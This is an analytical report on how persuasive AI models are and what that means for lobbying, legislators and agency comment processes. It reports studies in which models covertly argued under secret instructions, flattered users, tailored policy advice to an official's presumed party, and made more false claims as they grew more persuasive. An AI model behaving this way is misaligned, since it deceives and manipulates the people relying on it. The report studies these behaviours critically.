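|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points in the pooled results, more than any other group. The last row of the table uses only the second study, where AI moved opinion slightly more. AI's lead over the debaters before coaching, also measured within a single study, was 6.0 points.

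Over two four-hour coaching sessions, 43 returning debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and could read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with about 50 percent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance.

Averages could still hide an exceptional persuader, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each person, counting coached debaters twice. None of the 318 estimates beat the AI, and the highest, 9.9 points, was 4 points below it. Their method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional individual, so they also repeated the analysis without that adjustment. Three people then scored significantly above the AI, fewer than the 16 or so expected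 by chance alone.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers shortened its replies and delayed them to match the debaters' pace. Without these limits, it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. Models follow word limits loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target each day to bring the overall average to 51 words. With both limits in place, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under 2.

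### Getting people to act

People change their opinions more easily when doing so has no consequences, so the same team ran a fourth study with real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. Others talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

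That is a big gap, but Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The canvassers were also typing, and they presumably don't usually raise money that way.

Signing a petition is similar to what lobbying campaigns ask of people. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could persuade 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisers. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7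 in the second. The first experiment also found a small rise in donations to the organisations behind the petitions. Neither experiment included human persuaders, so the results don't show whether AI was more persuasive than a person would have been.

In the petition experiments, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found almost no correlation between how much each changed opinions and how many signatures it won. Results from research on attitudes may therefore not carry over to behavior. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It also increased signing, but less than any of the other seven strategies. The most effective approach for getting signatures let the model mix techniques, such as stirring emotion and helping people plan when and how to act, and raised signing by 23.7 points.

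Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions shifted mainly among those who didn't. A model can therefore help a company that wants letters sent or petitions signed by finding people who already agree and getting them to act, even if it changes nobody's mind.

### Why the models win

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI beat the experts by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasive effect. Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned, both by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat or felt understood fell about half as much.

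One comparison in the study's data fits poorly with the idea that the number of claims explains persuasiveness. Coaching added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54 percent increase, which implies that they made between four and five claims afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as the debaters. Either the debaters chose better claims or something besides the number of claims helped them.

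Studies also conflict on whether telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 issues, a prompt to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just said to be persuasive. But when Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt in their 2026 benchmark, it did no better overall than a plain one. It made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half. Conversations that suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, were associated with the largest changes in opinion, although the researchers hadn't assigned that tactic at random.

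Confident wording can't be the general explanation for AI's persuasiveness. Claude's success in the quiz went along with its heavier use of words such as "completely" and "totally", but the models that beat the debaters used fewer such words than the humans did.

Personalisation matters less than people often assume. Models in the 2025 experiments received each person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point. The models were probably already adapting to each person, since people say what they object to in a conversation.

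Training a model specifically to persuade did more, at least for weaker models. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted a dozen or more replies and sent the one the second model scored highest. This added an average of 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two open models, which anyone can download and modify. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o that was far larger and more expensive to run. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

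A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than the training it received after its initial training. Ten times more computing power in initial training predicted a gain of about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently afterwards. A company therefore wouldn't need the biggest model to persuade people, and it could use an open model to avoid any limits the large developers put on political use.

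Fact-checks of 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments rated 81 percent as accurate, but the share tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under the information prompt and 78 percent under the others. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

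The false claims don't seem to be why the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to invent its facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models apparently get more claims wrong when they try to produce many of them quickly. Participants in the study of expert persuaders could rarely tell when they were being given false claims, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether they felt their partner had lied.

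People notice false claims when they can check them. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one became less willing to follow it afterwards, with compliance falling from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. Human persuaders saw no similar drop. Claude's lead over them also started at 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. False claims may therefore hurt a persuader who deals with the same audience repeatedly more than these one-off conversations suggest.

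### What happens outside the lab

Every participant in these experiments had agreed to a conversation. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is the hard part of persuasion, and a field experiment published in November supports this. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform and paid 3,160 people to use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

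Part of the reason was that the assistant had few chances to persuade. It raised the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to steer people towards economic topics. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard an argument because of the instructions, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark evidently persuades much less than a sustained argument. People also rated the assistant as more biased and said they were less likely to keep using it.

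The instructions were deliberately mild, and a bolder company could push harder. But only a company that controls a chatbot people already use can persuade them covertly in this way. Most companies that lobby don't control one, so they have to approach people openly. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 percent replied. At that rate, texting a million people starts 17,000 conversations, and if a fifth of those changed someone's mind, the campaign would gain 3,400 supporters. That is negligible in most national elections, but it would be a respectable number of signatures on a petition about an obscure regulation.

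Tadepalli also argues that if AI persuasion worked, the Republicans would have beaten their polls, since they paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising. Instead they did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence because many other things affect an election, and because it concerns advertisements, whereas the experiments found their large effects in conversation.

The cost of reaching people also limits how much campaigns can save by using AI. Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that, with this cost included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. The total falls by only a quarter to a half, even though running the chatbot costs almost nothing. Better models would widen the difference, but they wouldn't make people easier to reach.

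Paid volunteers may also be unusually easy to persuade. In separate tests by Velez and colleagues, one conversation about basic income shifted the views of Prolific workers by 0.56 to 0.82 standard deviations, depending on the model, compared with 0.36 for registered voters on the researchers' platform. The comparison is rough because the conversations weren't identical. Payment alone doesn't explain why people listened, because participants in the 2025 experiments could leave with full pay after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average.

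Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. In September 2026 the researchers who had tested the expert persuaders contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. An earlier follow-up, by the team behind the 2025 experiments, found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month. A campaign timed for the week before a vote or a deadline would lose little of its effect, but one meant to shift opinion for years would need repeated conversations.

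Nearly all of this evidence comes from text. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a model about feminism. The model's tendency to flatter and agree with people affected how they felt about the conversation but was not associated with changes of opinion. No human persuaders took part, so whether AI would keep its lead over people in speech is unknown. People also have advantages face to face, such as rapport and reputation, that they lose in a text chat.

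Audiences may also become more resistant. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short general warning before a model tried to change their views, and the warning offered some protection. But labeling the AI may do little by itself, since Claude was as persuasive in the 2025 tuition experiment when it identified itself as an AI as when it posed as a human.

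### Whether "superhuman" is the right word

AI has beaten the best human persuaders tested, under roughly the same conditions, at one task: changing a stranger's stated opinion on a policy question in about 15 minutes of typed conversation. The humans included world champions who had chosen their topics, prepared for weeks and practiced against the AI.

The conditions may not have been equal, however. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, so the debaters had to type everything from scratch, whereas a real campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs. At equal speed and length the AI only tied with them, so its advantage comes from saying more in the time available. That advantage still matters in practice, because a company has no reason to slow its chatbot down. Debaters and canvassers also may not be the best human persuaders, and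 nobody has run the same test on top negotiators, salespeople or politicians.

The word is premature for other tasks. The donation result is striking, but it rests on 18 canvassers, one charity and a £1 bonus. For single written messages, which make up much of ordinary lobbying, the evidence is older and suggests that AI does about as well as people. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) found that arguments written by people and by GPT-4o-mini were about equally persuasive when participants simply read them, though only 33 people took part and the model was small.

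Linch ranks current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, well short of superhuman. The disagreement is mostly about scope, since this ranking covers deception, mass persuasion and building relationships as well as winning an argument in a chat. Lobbying also requires these broader skills. Clients pay lobbyists a premium for their connections, and no experiment has yet tested whether an AI model can build such connections.

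## Whether AI persuasion works on legislators and officials

The experiments in which AI beat champion debaters measured the opinions of ordinary people who had agreed to chat for a quarter of an hour. A company that wants a rule changed has to persuade a legislator, an agency official or a judge. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether talking to a model changes such a person's position. The answer has to come mostly from comparing officials with survey participants, and partly from studies of how officials respond to letters, evidence and software.

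### How officials differ from the public

Officials should be harder to persuade on subjects they already know well. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's persuasive advantage mainly to the amount of information it supplies, and a senator who has spent ten years on the Finance Committee has already heard most of the facts about carried interest. But the same senator may know no more about nicotine analogues than a survey participant does. Much of what companies want is in provisions on obscure subjects like this, where officials' prior knowledge protects them least.

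Officials also have staff, who read the material first and decide what to pass on. An aide with a free afternoon has a fair chance of catching a false statistic that someone in a fast chat might miss. That should make a persuader less effective if it makes dozens of claims and gets a fifth of them wrong. But aides are short of time, and many now use chatbots to check claims.

In the experiments, nobody argued the other side. A legislator working on a contested bill hears from both sides, and a rebuttal may undo much of a good argument's effect. This is a reason to expect AI persuasion to be less effective on big issues, but it hardly matters on small ones, where nobody has hired a lobbyist to object.

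The need for a written record makes agencies harder to persuade in some ways and easier in others. An agency has to publish reasons for a rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the reasons are poor, so an official convinced by a chatbot would still have to defend the result on paper. Emotional appeals are of little use for that. Detailed technical objections are more useful, because the agency must answer the significant ones, and a model can write them at little expense. Legislators face no such test, because courts don't review whether they had good reasons for a vote.

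Lobbyists deal with the same offices for years and lose access if they mislead them. Quiz takers who had good reason to think Claude was wrong trusted it less afterwards, and a legislative aide would probably do the same. But repeated dealings also help a persuader, because most of the effect of a conversation fades within months and a lobbyist who comes back every month can renew it.

Time may be the biggest obstacle. According to a summary of the 2025 persuasion experiments from LSE, where one of the researchers works, long, information-heavy conversations may be the hardest condition to reproduce in the real world. Companies send people rather than chatbots to lobby members of Congress, so AI can only help those people prepare. About eight hours of coaching, including some practice against the AI, raised the debaters' effect by only about one point, so coaching seems to pass on little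 of the model's advantage.

Finally, a legislator who changes their mind may still vote the same way, because party leaders and voters also influence the vote. In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the gap between opinion and action is probably wider for someone whose job depends on the action. The results of experiments on the public should apply best to technical provisions with no organised opposition, where an official knows little, hears one side and risks nothing by agreeing.

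### Experiments on legislators and judges

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University ran the closest thing to a direct test, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They had students write letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, such as gun control and taxes, and used the letters to train GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by GPT-3, and counted the replies.

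Overall, legislators answered the AI's letters only about 2 percentage points less often than the students'. Response rates did not reliably differ on gun control, health and education, but were about 4 points lower for the AI's letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. A few letters were recognizably AI-written, including one from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father.

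A reply is a weak measure of influence, since an office can send a form letter without intending to do what the writer wants. The experiment shows that a model from 2020 could write emails that passed for a constituent's, and today's models surely do so more easily. It doesn't show whether any email, written by a person or a model, changed a vote. The emails also imitated private citizens, whereas a corporate lobbyist writes for a client and wants the legislator to know it.

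Experiments with judges suggest that experienced officials can respond to the same material differently from other people. In one experiment, judges and students decided the same mock case. The judges gave less weight to the relevant precedent than the students and were more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant. *Judge AI* (2026) gave the case to GPT-4o, which followed the precedent, as the students had. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) did the same with another experiment, in which judges again paid little attention to the law, but sympathy did not sway them.

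Neither study tested persuasion, but both cast doubt on the assumption that an argument that works on laypeople will work on professionals. They also raise the possibility that a thorough and correct legal argument, a model's most obvious strength in court, influences judges less than lawyers think.

There is more research on how judges treat advice from software. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. In one, judges who saw the scores followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time, although some of them would have made the same decision anyway. Other studies found that judges often overrode the software. In a sample of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they used details of the case that it didn't. Judges evidently don't defer to a machine automatically. But these scores come from a tool that the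 court has adopted, and a judge has more reason to distrust a brief from one of the parties.

### The chatbots officials already use

AI may influence officials more through the assistants they choose to use than through lobbyists. The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 senior staffers in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. About as many said the same of experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day.

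Legislative staff use chatbots for work close to what lobbyists have traditionally done for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes aides using chatbots to draft amendments, suggest witnesses and write questions for hearings. One House office filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that began with a fragment of a chatbot conversation, including the time stamp. House guidance forbids staff from letting AI finalise legislation, but most of the aides interviewed said they didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of enforcement. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* reports that committee chairs in Brussels complained of a surge in amendments, some of which cited laws that don't exist.

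It is harder to say whether the assistants change what legislators think. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the Congressional Record through an AI detector and classed 25 percent of recently submitted documents as AI-generated. The AI-written speeches were more socially progressive than the others, even after Decker controlled for the legislator's ideology. The models may be moving members to the left, or the aides who like AI may be more progressive than their colleagues. The second explanation is hard to rule out because Decker also found that AI use follows staff from office to office.

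Another problem is that AI assistants may tailor their advice to the views officials are presumed to hold, which would make them poor persuaders. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports small tests by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, using prompts of the sort a German official might write to ask which policy the evidence most strongly supported. In one case the answer reversed when the prompt said the briefing was for a Christian Democrat politician instead of a Social Democrat. Other prompts produced no such reversal.

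A company that doesn't make chatbots has little control over what a legislative aide's AI assistant says. It can publish material and hope that the assistant finds it. AI developers are in a stronger position, because the people who regulate them use their products for research. There is no evidence that any developer has slanted its model's answers to win a policy fight. The secret instructions that Velez and colleagues gave their assistant had almost no effect, but the assistant could follow them only when the subject came up, whereas a legislative aide asks about policy directly.

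### What AI does inside a lobbying operation

Most lobbying work happens before anyone meets an official. The lobbyist has to notice that a bill matters to the client, work out what it would do, draft a letter or an amendment, estimate how members will vote and choose whom to approach. AI can do part of each of these steps.

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay 2023) tested the early steps of lobbying soon after ChatGPT appeared. The test gave an OpenAI model a summary of a bill and a company's description of its own business, and asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. The model got 75.1 percent of 485 cases right, about 20 more cases than always answering "no", which would have scored 70.9 percent. The previous OpenAI model scored only 52.2 percent. The newer model was also overconfident, since only 79 percent of the 433 answers it gave with confidence above 90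 out of 100 were right.

When the model judged a bill relevant, it wrote a letter to the bill's sponsor. In a letter for the drug company Alkermes, it praised a bill that would make Medicare, the US health programme for older people, negotiate drug prices, which few drug companies would want. Nay then added a reminder that the company seeks profit and dislikes restrictions, and an instruction to present its requests as serving broader aims. The second letter asked that negotiators consider research and manufacturing costs, which is much closer to what a real lobbyist would request. Today's models would be far better at judging which bills are relevant and at writing the letters, but the client would still have to know what it wants.

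There is less evidence about later steps. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which models predicted how legislators would vote. Most members usually vote with their party, so high average accuracy would not help a lobbyist much unless the models could also predict the votes of the few members who might go either way.

By 2026 lobbyists were using AI routinely, mostly for reading and writing. FiscalNote's *The 2026 State of Government Affairs Report* (2026), a survey of 181 professionals, found that 54 percent used it to analyse or summarise bills, up from 30 percent a year earlier. The share using it to work out a new law's impact rose from 18 to 33 percent. FiscalNote sells AI software for this work, and its sample may have changed between the two years, since the share of respondents who worked mainly on state policy jumped from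 24 to 63 percent. The survey also found that employers had become more cautious, with 41 percent very open to AI, down from 57 percent.

The products are moving from summaries towards recommendations. In July 2026, Quorum (2026), another software company, released an agent that identifies bills affecting a client and suggests a stance and priority for each, which a person then confirms. The Public Affairs Council, a professional association, teaches lobbyists to rehearse meetings with a model. Its *Delivering & measuring value with AI* (2026) advises uploading a policymaker's CV, speeches and position papers, then having the model play that person and ask difficult questions. Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes the real meeting go better. It might help more than the debaters' coaching did, because the lobbyist is preparing for one known person.

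### Microlegislation

The political scientist Amy McKay coined the word "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes without appearing to. She studied the 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that the Senate Finance Committee considered in 2009, along with the positions and donations of 866 lobbying groups. Senators turned some lobbyists' comments directly into amendments, and amendments were more likely to succeed when the groups behind them had given money to senators on the committee. Most studies find that donations do little to change votes on whole bills, so money may matter more in provisions that few people read.

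Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier explain how AI could mass-produce such provisions in *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, an essay on the Schneier on Security website. Their system has three parts:

1. A language model trained on past amendments writes a very large number of small changes to a bill and estimates whether a human reader would notice what each one does.
2. An economic model estimates how much each change would be worth to the client.
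3. A model of the network of legislators, donors and interest groups works out whom to approach, and with what, to get the best change passed.

Lobbyists now spend days or weeks writing and comparing alternative wordings, and Sanders and Schneier expect AI to do it almost instantly. They think the effect would be greatest in state and local government, where winning a seat can cost tens of thousands of dollars and few lobbyists find it worthwhile to work in every capital.

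The economic estimate looks like the weakest part. The value of a changed clause depends on how an agency will apply it, how a court will read it and how competitors will respond, none of which is in the text. The paper describes assessing impact as the hard step. A model can produce a million amendments, but if it cannot rank them reliably, someone with experience still has to read the shortlist.

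A 2025 fight over AI policy shows how much can depend on a few words. Congress was considering a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and negotiators changed the text to exempt some state laws that Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* argued that the new wording would fail to protect them, partly because it covered only laws that did not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden". Companies could have spent years in court over that phrase. Nothing suggests that AI wrote it, and people have always been able to write clauses like it.

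The clause never took effect because the Senate removed the whole ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Fechner, a lawyer who advises clients on public policy. The clever wording failed because microlegislation works when hardly anyone is reading, and journalists, state officials and advocacy groups were all watching this provision.

### Reaching officials through voters

A company can also try to persuade voters instead of the official. This avoids most of the obstacles, because voters are the same kind of people who took part in the experiments. But it adds a step, because the voters then have to do something that the official notices.

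Some evidence suggests that officials do respond. ModernAction, a website that helps people write to Congress, cites a Yale field experiment in which legislators who saw polling on opinion in their districts voted closer to that opinion, while the votes of those who didn't see the polling were unrelated to it. The site has an interest in people believing that contacting Congress works. The experiment also tested the effect of real opinion, measured by polling, rather than the effect of letters.

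AI could generate only a modest number of letters by honest means. At the reply rate of the 2026 texting campaign, a million texts start about 17,000 conversations. If each conversation raised the chance of signing by 15 percentage points, within the range Hackenburg and colleagues found for petitions, the campaign would gain about 2,550 signatures. That is about six for each of the 435 House districts, too few for any office to notice. If the company sends all the texts to the districts of a 50-member committee, each member gets about 50, which on an obscure bill might be more mail than the office has ever received about it.

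The estimate is probably generous, since people who reply to a political text are not paid to continue the conversation. Hedrih (2026) also notes in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that traditional campaigning still scales better than chatbots, even though chatbots cost less per voter persuaded. The campaign industry is nonetheless adopting AI quickly. In a survey by AAPC (2026), the US trade association for political consultants, 57 percent of respondents said they used it daily, up from 34 percent a year earlier.

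Instead of getting voters to write to legislators, a company could have a model write the letters, as Kreps and Kriner did. That is cheaper, but it is deceptive and makes letters less persuasive. Legislators have treated mail as a sign of strong feeling because writing takes effort. Kreps and Kriner expect them to discount mail as that effort disappears and to rely more on polls and town meetings. Real constituents would then find it harder to get legislators' attention by mail, and agencies that invite public comments face a similar problem.

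### What AI companies spend on their own lobbying

AI companies have the best access to persuasive models and a great deal at stake in Washington, so how they lobby is some evidence of whether AI persuasion works on officials. They have mostly hired human lobbyists. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, up from $560,000. Meta spent $7.1 million in the same quarter, according to Axios. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found from company disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61 percent more than a year before.

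Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million across all clients from AI-related work in 2025, according to an analysis by Bloomberg Government. That is about 3 percent of total federal lobbying spending in 2024. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists were working on AI issues.

These figures leave out election spending, whose totals are less clear. POGO mentions large donations to political campaigns, and Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) refers to hundreds of millions of dollars in the contest as a whole. Some AI companies favour more oversight, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was overstating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

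The industry's lobbying has had mixed results. It lost the vote on banning state AI laws 99 to 1. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), technology executives and a leading AI lobbyist met President Trump at the White House on 10 December 2025, and the next day he signed an order meant to thwart state AI laws. By late April 2026, federal agencies had missed three of the order's deadlines by more than a month. Access to the president may have helped get the order signed, but the administration already favoured deregulation, so it is hard to know how much difference the lobbying made.

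There is no public evidence that a model persuaded anyone in any of these episodes. The companies visibly bought lobbyists, meetings and campaign support, which any rich industry could have bought in 1995. If AI could already replace a well-connected lobbyist, its developers should have been the first to cut their lobbying budgets, so their continued spending suggests that it cannot. This evidence is suggestive at best, because their lobbyists presumably use AI too, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little reason to save a few million when Congress is considering dozens of bills that could affect it.

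### When rivals have the same tools

One reply to worries about AI persuasion is that both sides can use it. Nay suggested that cheaper lobbying might help nonprofits and individual citizens more than well-funded organisations. In Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, a lobbyist from a small firm similarly said that faster analysis could help such firms compete with larger ones. Sanders and Schneier disagree. Their system doesn't provide access or money, so they expect it to increase the advantages of those who already have both.

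Who is right depends on how AI changes each side's effort. Suppose a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort spent on an issue, and a company puts in 10 units against an advocacy group's 1. The company wins 91 percent of the time. If AI makes everyone ten times as productive, the odds stay the same. If AI instead gives each side 10 extra units, because research and drafting have become nearly free, the company has 20 units against 11 and wins 65 percent of the time. The possibility that Nay raised fits the second calculation. But if AI lets the company do more while the group lacks the contacts to use what its model produces, the company's advantage grows.

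Both calculations assume that the group takes part. On a minor tariff line or a definition in a tobacco law, there may be no opposing group, and then the company wins regardless of what tools its opponents could have bought. AI does make it cheaper to notice such provisions, because a small organisation that could never have read every bill in fifty states can now have a model do it. But the organisation still needs a reason to assign its few staff to a change that costs each member of the public a dollar a year.

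Journalists also benefit from these tools. For *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*, The Parliament used data compiled by an AI intelligence firm to count about 2,500 formal meetings between US organisations and members of the European Parliament since January 2025. Technology companies had 699 of them. Before such tools, few newsrooms would have tried such a tedious count. However, publishing it does not give opposing groups the same access to members.

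Legislators may gain more from AI than anyone. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, cite research on state bills which found that the legislatures with the fewest resources borrowed the most text from lobbyists and other states. They think one AI tool could do as much for an office as several extra staff. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where members have no full-time staff, uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A senator in that position depends less on lobbyists' free drafts but has nobody to check what the model writes.

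The reply is strongest where a model can read the text and somebody has time to act on the result. A watchdog's software can flag a suspicious amendment within minutes of its publication. But if the vote is the next morning, the watchdog has to find a legislator who will take its call that night, while the company's lobbyist probably already has contacts. Sanders and Schneier therefore want smaller bills, more time between amendments and votes, and a requirement that lobbyists publish what they asked for within days. None of these reforms involves AI, but all would help a group that has the software and lacks the contacts.

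## AI-written public comments and the load on agencies

US agencies, unlike legislators, have to review the comments they receive on a proposed rule and answer the significant ones. When Congress created that duty in 1946, writing a comment took effort, which limited the number of comments. As with letters to legislators, the effort was also a sign that the writer cared. A language model can write a passable comment in seconds, but the agency still has to review it.

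The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan calls burdens like this one "friction". His *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 kinds of writing that AI has made nearly effortless, from grant proposals to public comments. The best measurement he cites comes from a study by Yale researchers of 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a site where clients hire freelancers. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of hearing back by about half, but the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant heard back fell by half, and employers paid more attention to past work. Officials who can't judge a stranger's comment by the effort in it may likewise rely on who sent it, which would favour well-known trade associations.

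### How the work grows

Suppose an official needs five minutes to read a comment and note its points. A minor rule might draw 25 comments, which would take about two hours. A controversial one might draw 45,000, which would take 3,750 hours, or nearly two years of one person's full-time work.

Form letters take much less time to review than their number suggests. If 95 percent of the 45,000 comments are copies of one letter, software can find the copies. The official then reads that letter once, along with the 2,250 other comments, and finishes in under five weeks. But a campaign can now have a model write a different letter for each supporter. One supporter might complain that the reporting threshold is too low for small brokers, and another that family firms will face too much paperwork. These letters make the same point with few words in common, so software that looks for matching text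 treats them as different, and the official again needs nearly two years to read them all.

Additional comments add less to the time an agency spends answering than to the time it spends reading, because it can answer a thousand letters that make the same point with one paragraph. The time spent answering depends on the number of different points raised, so a company could create a lot of work with a single document. If its lawyers had a model draft 200 separate technical objections, and each took an official four hours to check and answer, that comment would take up 20 weeks of one official's full-time work.

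AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without supervision, could submit comments as well as write them. Agentic flooding means using these agents to file comments or requests faster than an office can handle. An April 2026 analysis for the California Legislature warned that anyone might soon be able to do this by clicking a button.

### What the US tax authority has seen

In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Tax Regulations*, a review of how the Treasury and the IRS make tax rules. It is the most detailed official account of the problem so far. In its random sample of ten proposed rules, nine drew between 0 and 129 comments. The tenth, on religious exemptions from health insurance requirements, drew 11,050.

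IRS officials pointed to two much larger cases outside the sample. An August 2023 proposal on digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, has 44,821 comments, and a December 2023 proposal on a tax credit for clean hydrogen has 29,989. Interest groups had given their members templates for the hydrogen comments. On the digital asset rule, some commenters wrote that they had used AI. Others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder to hear. Nobody knows how many people used AI, because the IRS can't identify comments written with AI's help.

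The IRS owns software that finds duplicates and near-duplicates, which it bought for lawsuits. It helped with the digital asset rule, but officials have used it on only about five rules. They sometimes find it slower than sorting by hand, because somebody has to upload the comments and set up accounts. Other IRS offices have discussed building an AI tool to analyse comments, although the agency's inventory of AI systems listed no such tool in January 2026. The agency's lawyers would first have to assess whether AI analysis meets the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements. They think the agency must consider every unique comment, whether or not a machine wrote it.

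GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for identifying, documenting and handling mass comments, including AI-assisted ones, because the agency has none. The Treasury disagreed, saying its guidelines reflect extensive experience and are deliberately flexible. GAO answered that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments.

Some evidence supports the Treasury's position. Officials told GAO that they had enough staff at the time and that the number of comments did not much change the schedule for either rule. The final digital asset regulation came out in July and December 2024, 11 and 16 months after the proposal. Opponents won in Congress, which passed a resolution in March 2025 that left the rule without legal force.

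Lawsuits may be a bigger worry than delay. IRS officials said that some taxpayers had asked courts to overturn tax rules because the agency had not adequately addressed comments. Some people GAO interviewed worried that commenters write to prepare a court case rather than to improve the rule. A company with that aim could use AI to draft 200 objections, any of which the agency might overlook. There seems to be no public case of this yet, but one would be hard to recognise because the comment would look like an ordinary one from a law firm.

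### Industry campaigns and borrowed names

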